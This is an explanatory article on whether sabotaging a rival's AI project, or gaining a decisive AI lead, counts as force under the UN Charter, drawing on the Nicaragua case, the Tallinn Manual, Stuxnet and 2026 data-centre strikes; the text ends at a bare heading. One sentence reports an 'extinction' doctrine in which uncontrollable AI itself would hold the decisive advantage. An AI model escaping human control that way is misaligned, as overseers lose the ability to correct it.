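# Does gaining a decisive AI advantage count as a use of force in international law?

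## The ban on force and what a decisive AI advantage is

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, the treaty that founded the organisation in 1945, forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. It is the central rule of the modern law on war and peace, and its drafters wrote it at the end of a war fought with armies, fleets and bombers. Some strategists now expect that a state could dominate others through a lead in artificial intelligence (AI). A state might gain such a lead without using an army, by sabotaging a rival's computers, refusing to sell it chips, or building a better system first. Whether Article 2(4) covers any of these acts depends on what lawyers mean by "force" and on whether the size of the resulting advantage matters.

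An act that counts as force breaches one of the most serious rules in international law, and in the gravest cases the victim may lawfully fight back. If the act does not count as force, the victim has milder remedies, and sometimes none.

### Article 2(4) and its exceptions

Under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, members must not threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Because of that last clause, a state cannot defend a limited strike by pointing out that it took no land and toppled no government.

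Article 2(4) binds only states. If a private company or a gang of hackers wrecks a foreign data centre, the article applies only if the law treats the wrecking as the act of a state, a question lawyers call attribution.

The UN Charter contains two exceptions to the ban on force. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorise force. Consent works as a third exception, since a government may invite foreign troops to fight on its soil. Australia named this exception in a 2020 statement on cyber operations, which appears in *Self-defence*, a reference page from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE).

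The Charter does not define force. The prevailing reading, which CCDCOE's *Use of force* takes from a standard commentary on the Charter, limits the word to armed force, which excludes economic pressure, however painful. But *Prohibited Force*, a book on the meaning of the term in international law, concludes that an act can be force without any weapon or release of kinetic energy, because what counts is whether its effects are physical. On this view, a hacker who opens the gates of a dam above a town uses force, while one who empties the town's bank accounts does not.

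### The ladder of wrongs

Lawyers rank four wrongs by severity, from a breach of sovereignty, through prohibited intervention and the use of force, to armed attack. The ranking comes from the 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The judges never listed the four together, but later readers assembled the order from passages across the judgment.

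In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States also mined Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base. The Court could not rule on the claim under the Charter because of a reservation the United States had made when accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The judges therefore applied customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. They found that the customary ban on force is essentially the same as the ban in Article 2(4), so lawyers use the case to interpret the Charter.

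Sovereignty here means a state's authority over its own territory, including its ports, coastal waters and the air above them. Another state can breach it without hurting anyone. The Court found that unauthorised American flights over Nicaragua were enough to breach Nicaragua's sovereignty.

Intervention is prohibited only if it bears on a matter that the target state has the right to decide for itself, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy, and uses coercion, which the judges called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention. Funding the contras met both conditions, but the judges held that funding alone was not a use of force.

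Arming and training the contras did amount to force, and so did the mining and the direct attacks. The Court classed only "the most grave forms of the use of force" as armed attacks. These include an invasion by regular troops. They also include sending armed bands, if the "scale and effects" of their operation would have made it an armed attack rather than "a mere frontier incident" had regular forces carried it out. Giving weapons to rebels in another state does not count as an armed attack.

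One act can involve several of these wrongs. The United States both used force and breached Nicaragua's sovereignty when it mined the country's ports. A use of force is usually also an intervention, because force is always coercive. A state that fails to prove a use of force may therefore still win by proving a lesser wrong, such as intervention or a breach of sovereignty.

What the victim may do in reply changes at each level:

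| Wrong | Lawful reply by the victim |
|---|---|
| Breach of sovereignty | Countermeasures, if sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right |
| Prohibited intervention | Countermeasures |
| Use of force short of an armed attack | Countermeasures; lawyers dispute whether limited force is also lawful |
| Armed attack | Necessary and proportionate force in self-defence, alone or with allies |

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is excused because it responds to another state's breach. It must not involve the use of force. Suppose one state hacks a power station in another to extract a concession over a shared river. The victim may then hack the first state's irrigation controls. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The victim should first call on the other state to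 stop, unless the matter is urgent. Its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end once the other state complies. The purpose is to make the other state comply with the law, so an act taken purely as punishment does not qualify. Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or cutting off aid, are called retorsion and need no such excuse.

The "if" in the table's first row reflects an unresolved dispute over whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break. *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an article by Jensen about the expert manual of the same name, which he helped write, sets out the competing views. The manual's experts thought a state could break the rule, for instance when its agent plugs a USB stick carrying malware into a computer on foreign soil. Gary Corn, then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, argued that sovereignty is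 a background principle that cannot itself be breached, though binding rules such as the ban on force derive from it. Jensen takes a middle position, that the content of sovereignty varies from one domain to another. If Corn is right, a state that secretly breaks into a rival's AI laboratory may violate no rule of international law until its conduct becomes coercive. In that case, the rival would have no breach to justify a countermeasure.

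It is less clear how a state may respond to force that falls short of an armed attack. The United States had argued that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua, which it accused of arming rebels in El Salvador and making cross-border raids. The Court ruled that such acts, even if proved, could have justified only proportionate countermeasures by those three states, and no force by a third state on their behalf. It did not settle everything that a direct victim may do. The usual view is that the victim may not use force, because the Commission's articles bar forcible countermeasures. Judge Bruno Simma disagreed in a separate opinion in the Court's 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, arguing that a victim may use limited and proportionate military force. The United States goes further and holds that any unlawful use of force gives the victim a right to self-defence,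 a position that CCDCOE describes as an outlier.

On the majority view, then, a state can suffer a use of force and still have no right to use force in reply. Some governments would narrow this gap by adding up a series of smaller attacks and treating the total as one armed attack. An August 2026 opinion piece in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, observed that no court has endorsed the idea. The 1986 judges did leave this possibility open. They asked whether Nicaragua's alleged border raids amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, but found they had too little information to decide. The point could matter a good deal to a state whose AI project suffers a long series of small acts of sabotage.

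Even after a clear armed attack, the victim may use only necessary and proportionate force. The Court found that the United States had met neither condition. American support for the contras was unnecessary because it began months after El Salvador's army had repulsed the rebels' main offensive in January 1981, and the mining of ports was disproportionate to the aid the rebels had received. Allies may join in only if the victim declares that it has been attacked and asks for help. El Salvador did so publicly in August 1984, about three years after the American operations started. The Court expressly left open whether a state may act against an imminent attack.

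### Rule 69 and its eight factors

The judges in the 1986 case dealt with mines and guerrillas. For cyber operations, the usual guide is the Tallinn Manual, in which legal experts restate how existing international law applies to them. The Tallinn centre convened the experts after cyber attacks on Estonia in 2007. The first edition appeared in 2013 and the second, Tallinn Manual 2.0, in 2017. According to Jensen, every expert had to agree to a rule before it was included, and more than fifty states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, reviewed the draft of the second edition. The experts did not intend to make law, and the Manual is not binding.

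Under Rule 69 of the second edition, a cyber operation is a use of force "when its scale and effects are comparable to non-cyber operations" that count as a use of force. CCDCOE quotes a 2020 statement in which Australia adopted much the same test.

The phrase "scale and effects" comes from the Nicaragua judgment, which uses it to distinguish armed attacks from frontier incidents. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 uses it in Rule 69 to distinguish force from acts below that threshold. The rule compares cyber operations with conventional acts that count as force, but does not specify which acts those are. This test works well when a conventional attack could cause the same harm, as with opening a dam's floodgates, but badly for harm that soldiers and bombs do not normally cause, such as the loss of a lead in AI.

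The Manual offers eight factors to help with the harder cases. It builds on seven that Michael Schmitt, the law professor who edited both editions, proposed in 1999, and adds an eighth, military character. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, explains Schmitt's version.

- Severity is the amount of harm to people and property, together with the importance of the national interests at stake.
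- Immediacy is the speed at which the harm appears, since slow harm leaves time to settle the quarrel or limit the damage.
- Directness is the closeness of the link between the act and the harm, and it weakens with every intermediate step.
- Invasiveness is the depth of the intrusion, so that breaking into a well-guarded system weighs more than breaking into an open one.
- Measurability is the ease with which the victim can identify and count the harm.
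- Military character is the strength of the operation's connection with armed forces or military activity.
- State involvement runs from operations that a state's own organs carry out to operations in which it merely has some part.
- Presumptive legality counts against a finding of force when the act belongs to a type that international law does not forbid, such as propaganda or espionage.

An effect can be direct without being immediate. The chapter *elements of use of force* gives the example of nuclear weapons, some of whose worst effects arrive late even though nothing else has to happen between the detonation and the harm.

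Severity is the most important factor on the list and the only one that can settle a case by itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, an operation that physically injures people or damages property is a use of force on that ground alone, while one that causes only slight inconvenience or annoyance never is. If a foreign army openly took a ministry's website offline for an afternoon, few states would call it force, even if the operation was instant, deeply invasive and easy to measure. Severity matters this much because of what Article 2(4) prohibits. If it prohibits armed force, and the mark of armed force is that it breaks things and hurts people, then an operation that does either qualifies. The other factors matter when the harm is serious but not physical.

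The second half of the severity factor is the important part for AI. The more an operation's consequences impinge on critical national interests, the more they weigh towards a finding of force. This is the only part of the test where the strategic value of an AI project can count directly. That value can support a finding of force but, unlike physical harm, is not sufficient for one.

All eight factors are predictions about how governments will react, not legal criteria that a state can breach or a tribunal has to apply. The Congressional Research Service writes that states will be "less likely" to hold an actor responsible for force where the link between act and harm is thin, and more "inclined" to see force where another government is closely involved. Governments have also declined a chance to make the test firmer. According to The National, a UN working group that negotiated for five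 years removed a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force, after some members objected.

The eight factors are used to forecast what governments will call force, so the answer about AI can change when governments' opinions change. If enough governments came to regard losing an AI race as a harm on a par with losing a fleet, the same factors, correctly applied, would begin to give different results, even if no treaty had been amended.

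### What makes an AI advantage decisive

A decisive AI advantage is an AI lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. Writers on AI strategy often call it a "decisive strategic advantage", and the idea predates the current generation of AI systems. Whether a state has one depends on its rivals' systems as well as its own, so the same system might give it a decisive advantage while rivals have nothing like it, but no advantage two years later, once they have caught up.

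*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, distinguishes two levels of AI advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from the most extreme actions against them. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also have upset the nuclear balance, and could decide its rivals' fate. Strictly, only the monopoly is decisive, because a country that can still destroy its opponent's cities can still refuse a demand. But subnuclear dominance might be just as decisive against the great majority of states, which have no nuclear weapons.

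New weapons are the most obvious route to either level. Below the nuclear threshold, Hendrycks and colleagues mention a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and advanced drones. Upsetting the nuclear balance would mean undermining deterrence, which works because an attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of the other side's weapons in a first strike, since some are hidden on submarines or moved around on mobile launchers. If AI made the ocean "transparent" or could pinpoint every launcher, retaliation would become less certain, and a missile defence good enough to stop any surviving weapons would prevent it. AI-generated deception might also leave a government unable to tell what its enemy was doing.

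A second route is through AI research itself. Once AI systems can do that research without human help, each advance can speed up the next, which the paper calls "intelligence recursion". Its example is one AI that matches a world-class researcher and works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. A fast enough recursion could produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which would then speed up every kind of weapons research at once. The first state to build it might keep its lead for years, or permanently.

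A country could also gain a decisive advantage through its economy. Capable AI agents can do the work of skilled workers, so a country's output may come to depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. This route is slower and looks much like ordinary growth.

All of these concern what the leading state builds, but a state can also widen its lead by wrecking a rival's machines, spoiling its training runs or cutting off its supply of compute (the chips and data centres on which AI systems run). Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats of such sabotage to deter every bid for dominance, and they call this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

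Experts disagree about whether a decisive AI advantage is possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts their views into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first state with superintelligence to be able to neutralise its opponents easily and then hold its position. The "extinction" camp agrees that the technology would be that powerful but doubts that any state could control it, so the AI itself would hold the advantage. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without producing any military technology that lets one state prevail over all others. The legal question can arise before this dispute is settled, because a government that believes the dominance doctrine has a motive to sabotage its rivals whether or not the doctrine is true.

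### Two states and one training cluster

A hypothetical example separates the strategic stakes from the legal ones. State A and State B are at peace and roughly level in AI. B trains its most advanced systems on a single cluster of 100,000 AI chips, and it has no second site and no ally with chips to lend. If B loses the use of the cluster, it falls a year behind A, which is enough to give A a decisive AI advantage.

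A year is long enough for so large a result if AI progress is speeding up AI research. At the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, A would complete ten years of research at the old pace in those twelve months, while B was still rebuilding. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

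The example is designed to favor the view that strategic effects should count as force. A real power would probably have several clusters, and losing one would set it back by an uncertain amount. In the example, the setback is certain and its consequence is the worst a state can suffer short of destruction. If strategic effect alone could make an act a use of force, it would do so in this case.

A could produce the same result by different means. It might hit the cluster with missiles, or use malware to make the cooling system fail until the chips burn out. It might lock B out of the machines without damaging them, or corrupt the training data so that months of computation produce a useless model. If the chips were wearing out, A could refuse to sell replacements. A might also leave B's cluster alone and open the same one-year gap by working faster. In every case B ends up equally far behind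 and equally exposed. A rule based on strategic results would have to treat all of these acts alike, and nobody seriously argues that outpacing a rival is the same wrong as firing missiles at its building.

Schmitt discussed a case similar to this example in 1999. *Views on the Use of Force in Cyberspace*, an appendix to a US National Academies study of cyberattack, summarises two cases from the article in which he first proposed the factors. In the first, hackers disable an air traffic control system in bad weather and an airliner crashes. Schmitt counted that as force because the deaths were severe, obvious and close in time to the act. In the second, hackers disrupt a university's network to set back military research in its laboratories. Schmitt did not count that as force, partly because nobody suffered and nothing broke. The result the attackers wanted, a weaker enemy on some future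 battlefield, was also remote and depended on much else, such as whether the researchers could regenerate their data and whether another laboratory was doing similar work.

State B's cluster is like the university laboratory, except that the second reason, directness, no longer helps A much. B has no other site, so its setback follows from losing this one. When A locks B out of its chips or corrupts its data, the case against calling the act force therefore has to rest almost entirely on the absence of physical damage.

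## Destroying machines: Stuxnet and the data-centre strikes of 2026

A state that bombs another state's computing cluster clearly uses force, and the Tallinn Manual isn't needed to establish this. In 2026, three governments did something similar when they sent drones against privately owned data centres.

### The strikes on Amazon and Yandex

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Soon afterwards, a drone that came down near a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, seems to have damaged it. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published by Just Security that month, says it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain data centre. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from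 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the strikes as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage. In September Amazon concluded that it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

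Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centres that same month. One drone struck a site in Kyiv's business district and killed four people in the area, and the wider campaign left about 100,000 households without internet, according to *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Tom's Hardware).

Ukraine then attacked Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine and develops AI models. Ukrainian drones shut down a site at Sasovo on 8 October, disabled several modules at Kaluga on 9 October and shut down a third site, in Vladimir, on 11 October. The Sasovo site housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI.

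It is uncertain how far this set back Yandex's AI work. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarises an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, which found that all three supercomputers had stopped. Yandex cooled its servers with outside air, so they drew in soot and short-circuited. T-invariant thought cleaning them could take six months, and replacing the damaged American chips under sanctions would take years. Yandex confirmed that the drones had damaged its infrastructure but said it could not tell when the equipment would work again.

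Each government gave a reason. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Russia's Defence Ministry said that two centres it hit in Kyiv processed data for the Ukrainian army, according to *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called the Kaluga strike "our tit-for-tat response" (*Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia*, 2026). Kyiv also said it wanted to hit infrastructure that earns money for Russia's war, the Bulgarian outlet Vesti.bg (2026) reported, citing the BBC.

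### Why lawyers argued about targets

None of the three governments claimed that its strikes fell short of force, and none could plausibly have done so. In 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a definition of aggression, the most serious kind of unlawful force. Its examples include bombardment of another state's territory and "the use of any weapons" against that territory. The purpose of the building makes no difference. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* reports that in July 2026 Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries and killed eight employees. Those strikes destroyed no supercomputers, but they were force in the same sense as the strikes on Yandex.

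Lawyers separate whether a state may fight, which Articles 2(4) and 51 govern, from how it must fight once a war is under way, which the law of armed conflict governs. That law binds aggressor and victim equally, so Just Security left Article 2(4) out of its analysis of the Gulf strikes. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) likewise treats the Russian and Ukrainian justifications as claims about lawful targets. Ukraine has been resisting a full-scale invasion since 2022. If self-defence covers that resistance as a whole, lawyers don't have to reassess each cross-border drone attack under Article 2(4).

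Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may strike an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs an army's AI systems would meet this test. Iran's stated reason fails it, because an attacker has to establish what a building is for before bombing it. Russia's reason could meet the test if true, but Ukraine's foreign minister denied it. Ukraine's reasons are weaker than Russia's on their face. "Tit-for-tat" is not part of the test. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* reports that Michael Schmitt rejects economic advantage as a ground for attack, so on his view lost revenue does not count either.

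The Gulf strikes are closer to the two-state example, because the UAE and Bahrain were not already fighting Iran. Just Security concluded that Iran's bombardment started an armed conflict with each of them. Iran therefore needed a justification under the Charter for the first drone strikes, and it would have to explain how defending itself against the United States and Israel entitled it to set fire to a building in the UAE. The issue may well come up again because, as UNIDIR points out, the computing power behind one state's army can be located in a neutral country, which gives that army's enemy a motive to strike there.

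In the two-state example, A and B are at peace, so A cannot justify attacking B's cluster by pointing out that it trains military AI. A state with no right to use force may not attack even military targets.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet is the best-known case in which a state apparently destroyed another state's machines without explosives. It was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and it interfered with the industrial controls at Natanz, an Iranian plant where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to enrich it. Centrifuges began to break. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, after it had spread beyond the plant. The analyst Van Dine calls it the first targeted cyber attack to cause physical damage to highly sensitive infrastructure.

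A press account reprinted in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) attributes the Stuxnet worm to the United States and Israel, and says the last wave of attacks temporarily took out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges Iran had spinning. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, also puts the loss at nearly 1,000, but out of 9,000. On these figures, Iran lost somewhere between a ninth and a fifth of its centrifuges. Its government admitted only to problems with a limited number of them.

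The experts who wrote the first Tallinn Manual agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was a use of force, Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013). They had already agreed that, at a minimum, a cyber operation that harms people or damages objects is a use of force, according to a passage of the manual quoted in SecurityWeek. They disagreed on whether the damage was severe enough to make Stuxnet an armed attack. The National calls it an armed attack without qualification, but the experts' disagreement is a better guide to the state of the law.

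That disagreement mattered for Iran because, on the majority view, it could use force in self-defence only if Stuxnet was an armed attack. Under the United States' broader doctrine, Iran could lawfully have used force in self-defence against the state responsible whether or not Stuxnet met that threshold.

### What the silence proves

No state has adopted the experts' conclusion. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen observed in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* in January 2024 that many people argue Stuxnet was a use of force, but that no state, including Iran, had asserted this.

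A sceptic could argue that the Charter's meaning depends partly on how states interpret it, and that if Iran will not call Stuxnet a use of force, governments may not believe that code can be one, even though the Tallinn Manual, written by a group of academic experts, concludes that it can.

But a government can keep quiet for many reasons. The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law allow silence to count as acceptance only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Iran may not have been in a position to react at first, because it had to work out that sabotage was making its machines fail and then prove who was responsible. It was also playing down the damage, and a formal complaint would have required it to describe that damage. A government that announces it has suffered a use of force will also be asked how it plans to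 respond. Other states had less to hide, but any that hoped to run similar operations did not want to help establish that such operations were illegal.

Governments often don't invoke Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on force, even when the harm is beyond doubt. Erin Pobjie, an international lawyer at the University of Essex, compared several poisonings widely blamed on foreign states. Alexander Litvinenko died in London in 2006 from a radioactive substance, and Kim Jong-nam died in Malaysia in 2017 from a nerve agent. No state invoked Article 2(4) in either case. Britain was the only state to invoke it after someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in England in 2018. Nobody concludes from these cases that the ban doesn't cover poisoning.

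So governments' silence over Stuxnet is weak evidence that it was lawful or that it fell short of force. But the silence does weaken the experts' conclusion in one respect, because the eight factors in the Tallinn Manual are supposed to predict how governments will classify an operation, and in the clearest case so far governments have declined to classify it. The case for calling Stuxnet force rests on legal argument and on general statements, such as Australia's adoption of the "scale and effects" test.

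### Physical effects without physical means

Pobjie made the fullest version of that argument in the 2024 chapter *elements of use of force*, using elimination to work out what an act must involve to count as force.

The obvious test for a use of force is whether a weapon was used. The International Court of Justice has said that the ban on force applies "regardless of the weapons employed", which suggests that there must be a weapon. Pobjie replies that the category explains nothing, because almost any object can be used to do damage. In 2017 North Korea fired missiles, apparently without warheads, over the Japanese island of Hokkaido. They were not weapons, because they fell into the sea and did no physical harm. If one had struck a town, its speed and fuel would have made it a weapon.

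The clear cases of force all have a physical effect, but they don't all involve kinetic energy, the energy that a bullet or a blast transfers to whatever it hits. Everyone accepts that the ban on force covers chemical and biological weapons, which can kill without any impact. A state might also use force by diverting a river, poisoning a water supply or letting a fire spread across a border. Pobjie therefore concludes that physical means are not essential. On this argument, a computer worm that breaks centrifuges is no harder to classify than a bomb that breaks them.

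The main objection is that the argument barely distinguishes force from other kinds of pressure. Suppose a country stops exporting insulin to a neighbour, and patients there die. The physical effects are as bad as those of a bombing, and if the means don't matter, it is hard to see why the export ban isn't force. Yet most lawyers hold that economic pressure falls outside Article 2(4).

Pobjie answers that the effects must also be direct. Patients die after an export ban only if no other country sells insulin, the stocks run out and the government finds no substitute. By contrast, once malware has disabled a safety system, the machine breaks regardless of what anyone else decides. This answer resolves the insulin case but weakens the original claim, because a test of directness looks at how the harm came about, and so the way a state acts matters after all.

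Christian Henderson, another scholar of the law on force, argues that a state can breach the ban without hurting anyone or damaging anything. For example, an army might occupy a country that puts up no resistance. Pobjie's full theory allows for such a case. Pobjie weighs physical force, direct physical effects, the target, gravity and hostile intent together, and none of them is essential. Physical damage is therefore strong evidence of force, but an act that causes none can still be a use of force.

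### Malware against State B's cluster

Suppose that A plants malware in the cooling system of B's cluster. The pumps stop, and thousands of chips overheat and fail permanently. This is a use of force under both Pobjie's argument and the Tallinn experts' minimum, because A has destroyed objects on B's territory and the code caused the damage without a decision by anyone else. Rule 69 gives the same result, because a commando who smashed the chips with a hammer would plainly be using force. It doesn't matter who owns the cluster, just as it didn't matter that Amazon and Yandex owned the property destroyed in the data-centre strikes.

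A would still be using force if it ruined the pumps but not the chips. B would recover sooner, but its equipment would still be damaged. If automatic safeguards switched everything off before anything broke, B would have suffered only a loss of function, and it would be much harder to say whether A had used force.

The year that B falls behind plays almost no part in this reasoning. Stuxnet is a good example, because its strategic effect is still in doubt. According to *A Fierce Domain*, the worm did not cripple Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and it is unclear how much closer to a bomb Iran would otherwise have been. The Tallinn experts could still agree that it was a use of force, because they only had to establish that the centrifuges broke.

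The law is less certain if B's engineers find the malware before it does any harm, because state practice on failed attacks is mixed. The United States treated a foiled plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush in Kuwait in 1993 as an armed attack, but governments have not mentioned Article 2(4) after some other failed attacks.

It is also unclear whether an accident can count as a use of force. According to the press account in the ICRC's casebook, Stuxnet escaped from Natanz because of a programming error and spread around the world. If A's malware escaped the same way and burned out chips in some third country, A would say it never meant to touch them. The Belgian scholar Olivier Corten thinks such a mistake is not a use of force. In 1968 Swiss artillery fired five shells into Liechtenstein by mistake during an exercise, and nobody invoked Article 2(4). Ian Brownlie, who wrote a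 classic study of the subject, opposed any requirement of intent because he thought it would create loopholes. Cyber operations make his worry more pressing, since a worm's creator can always say it spread further than intended.

### How much damage is enough

Taken literally, the Tallinn minimum would make burning out a single chip a use of force. Whether the law goes that far depends on an older scholarly debate about small uses of force, which concerned incidents involving border patrols and stray submarines.

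Corten holds that some acts are too minor to breach Article 2(4), even if they break other rules. His examples include police who chase a suspect across a border or abduct someone from another country. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American scholar, agrees that there is a minimum level of force but sets it higher. In 1982 Sweden used depth charges and mines to try to force a foreign submarine to the surface. O'Connell accepts that this was armed force but thinks it was too limited to breach Article 2(4). She also excludes cyber operations from the article.

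Tom Ruys, a Belgian scholar, argues that any armed confrontation between two states falls under the law on force, however small or local. He objects that Corten relies heavily on cases in which governments failed to mention Article 2(4), and treats their silence as a legal opinion. The same weakness undermines the sceptical reading of Stuxnet. Pobjie sides with Ruys but accepts that gravity can decide doubtful cases, such as those in which the harm is temporary.

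Ruys's argument is stronger, but the disagreement matters less for State B than one might expect. Most of the acts that Corten would exempt resemble policing, such as a patrol chasing a smuggler over the border, and are not directed at the neighbouring government. Sabotage of a rival's main AI project is directed at the rival state, and Corten himself says that even limited military measures breach Article 2(4) when a state admits that they are part of a policy against another state. Destroying one chip might still be too trivial for anyone to pursue, but it would gain A nothing, and an attack large enough to affect the AI race would be well above any minimum that Corten has in mind. Only O'Connell's exclusion of cyber operations would help A, and it is hard to reconcile with the Tallinn experts' conclusions about Stuxnet.

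It is harder to say when the damage becomes an armed attack. The losses at Natanz would be proportionate to losing between 11,000 and 20,000 of B's 100,000 chips, and the Tallinn experts disagreed about whether damage on that relative scale was an armed attack. If A destroyed all 100,000, B would have a stronger claim than Iran had, because the physical loss would be far greater and the cluster's importance to B's security could properly add weight here. The threshold may not be very high. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify self-defence.

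Even then, B could use only the force it needed to defend itself. It could strike the unit running the operation if more attacks were on the way. If the operation was over and the chips were already destroyed, B could not lawfully bomb A's data centres just to erase A's lead in AI.

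## Disabling without destroying: the Caracas blackout of January 2026

Malware that burns out chips or wrecks centrifuges leaves physical damage the victim can point to, but many cyber operations do not. A power grid goes dark and comes back, or a server stops accepting its owner's password, and afterwards every component works as well as before. Lawyers call this loss of function, and governments disagree about whether it can ever be a use of force. The United States may have caused a prominent example in Caracas in January 2026, but that blackout happened during an armed raid.

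### What happened to the lights

On 3 January 2026 US forces entered Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug and weapons charges. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. President Trump said afterwards that "the lights of Caracas were largely turned off due to a certain expertise". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had been "layering different effects" to clear a path for the troops. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that neither remark reveals what the hackers did.

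Unnamed officials told The New York Times that hackers working for the US government had cut the power, restored it within a few minutes, and interfered with air-defence radar, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Most residents noticed little, but some neighbourhoods near the base where US troops captured Maduro were without power for much longer. SecurityWeek says the newspaper reported up to 36 hours, while SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated* says it reported up to three days.

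There is also good evidence of physical damage. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm in conflicts, quotes a statement from Venezuela's state electricity company that the attack had "severely damaged" two substations and put several transmission lines out of service. Videos showed damage at a third substation, inside the Fuerte Tiuna military complex. Experts who reviewed the footage told the trade publication CyberScoop that it showed large bullet holes and that the damage alone could explain the outages. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) adds that neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed a cyber cause. Other military experts suspected graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment.

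The two accounts are compatible. An expert quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) argued that bombed equipment would not have come back on right away, which suggests that something less destructive caused the short outages. Gunfire or missiles would explain the long ones. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, told CyberScoop that hackers might have gone first so that more missiles got through. If so, a cyberattack cut power to parts of Caracas for minutes, while damage from weapons left a few districts without power for a day or more. But Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, said that very few areas had lost power for only a few minutes, so even this limited role for hackers is uncertain.

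### Why Caracas settles little

The raid was a use of force regardless of the hacking. Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* calls it a clear violation of Article 2(4), because the United States struck targets in the capital and abducted the president without Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence. Venezuelan officials said at least 80 people died. Governments could condemn the raid on those facts, and any that defended it had to justify the troops and air strikes, so neither side needed to decide whether the blackout alone would have been a use of force.

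Germany said in a 2021 position paper, which CCDCOE reproduces, that when a cyber operation is one component of a wider physical attack, lawyers can assess it as part of the wider incident. This is sensible, because if commandos cut a garrison's telephone wires before storming it, nobody asks whether the wire-cutting was a separate use of force. But it means that even if the United States fully admitted disabling the grid, the case would be a poor precedent for a blackout caused without sending troops.

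In December 2025, a few weeks before the blackout, a cyberattack took down the website of Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, and reportedly suspended deliveries of oil cargoes. This is a better test case than the blackout because no soldiers accompanied the cyberattack, although the United States had seized one of the company's tankers the week before. But the known harm was small, and the attribution is unproven. PDVSA blamed the US government, but RUSI says that independent researchers have not confirmed this.

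The cyberattacks that cut off electricity to Ukrainians in 2015 are a more serious example. The opinion piece in The National that classes Stuxnet as an armed attack classes these as armed attacks too. This is hard to reconcile with the article's own test, which allows a military response only to death, injury or substantial physical destruction, because the article mentions none of these in Ukraine. By contrast, according to CCDCOE, as of 2022 no state that had suffered a non-destructive cyber operation against its critical infrastructure had suggested it was a use of force.

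### Minutes, three days, a month

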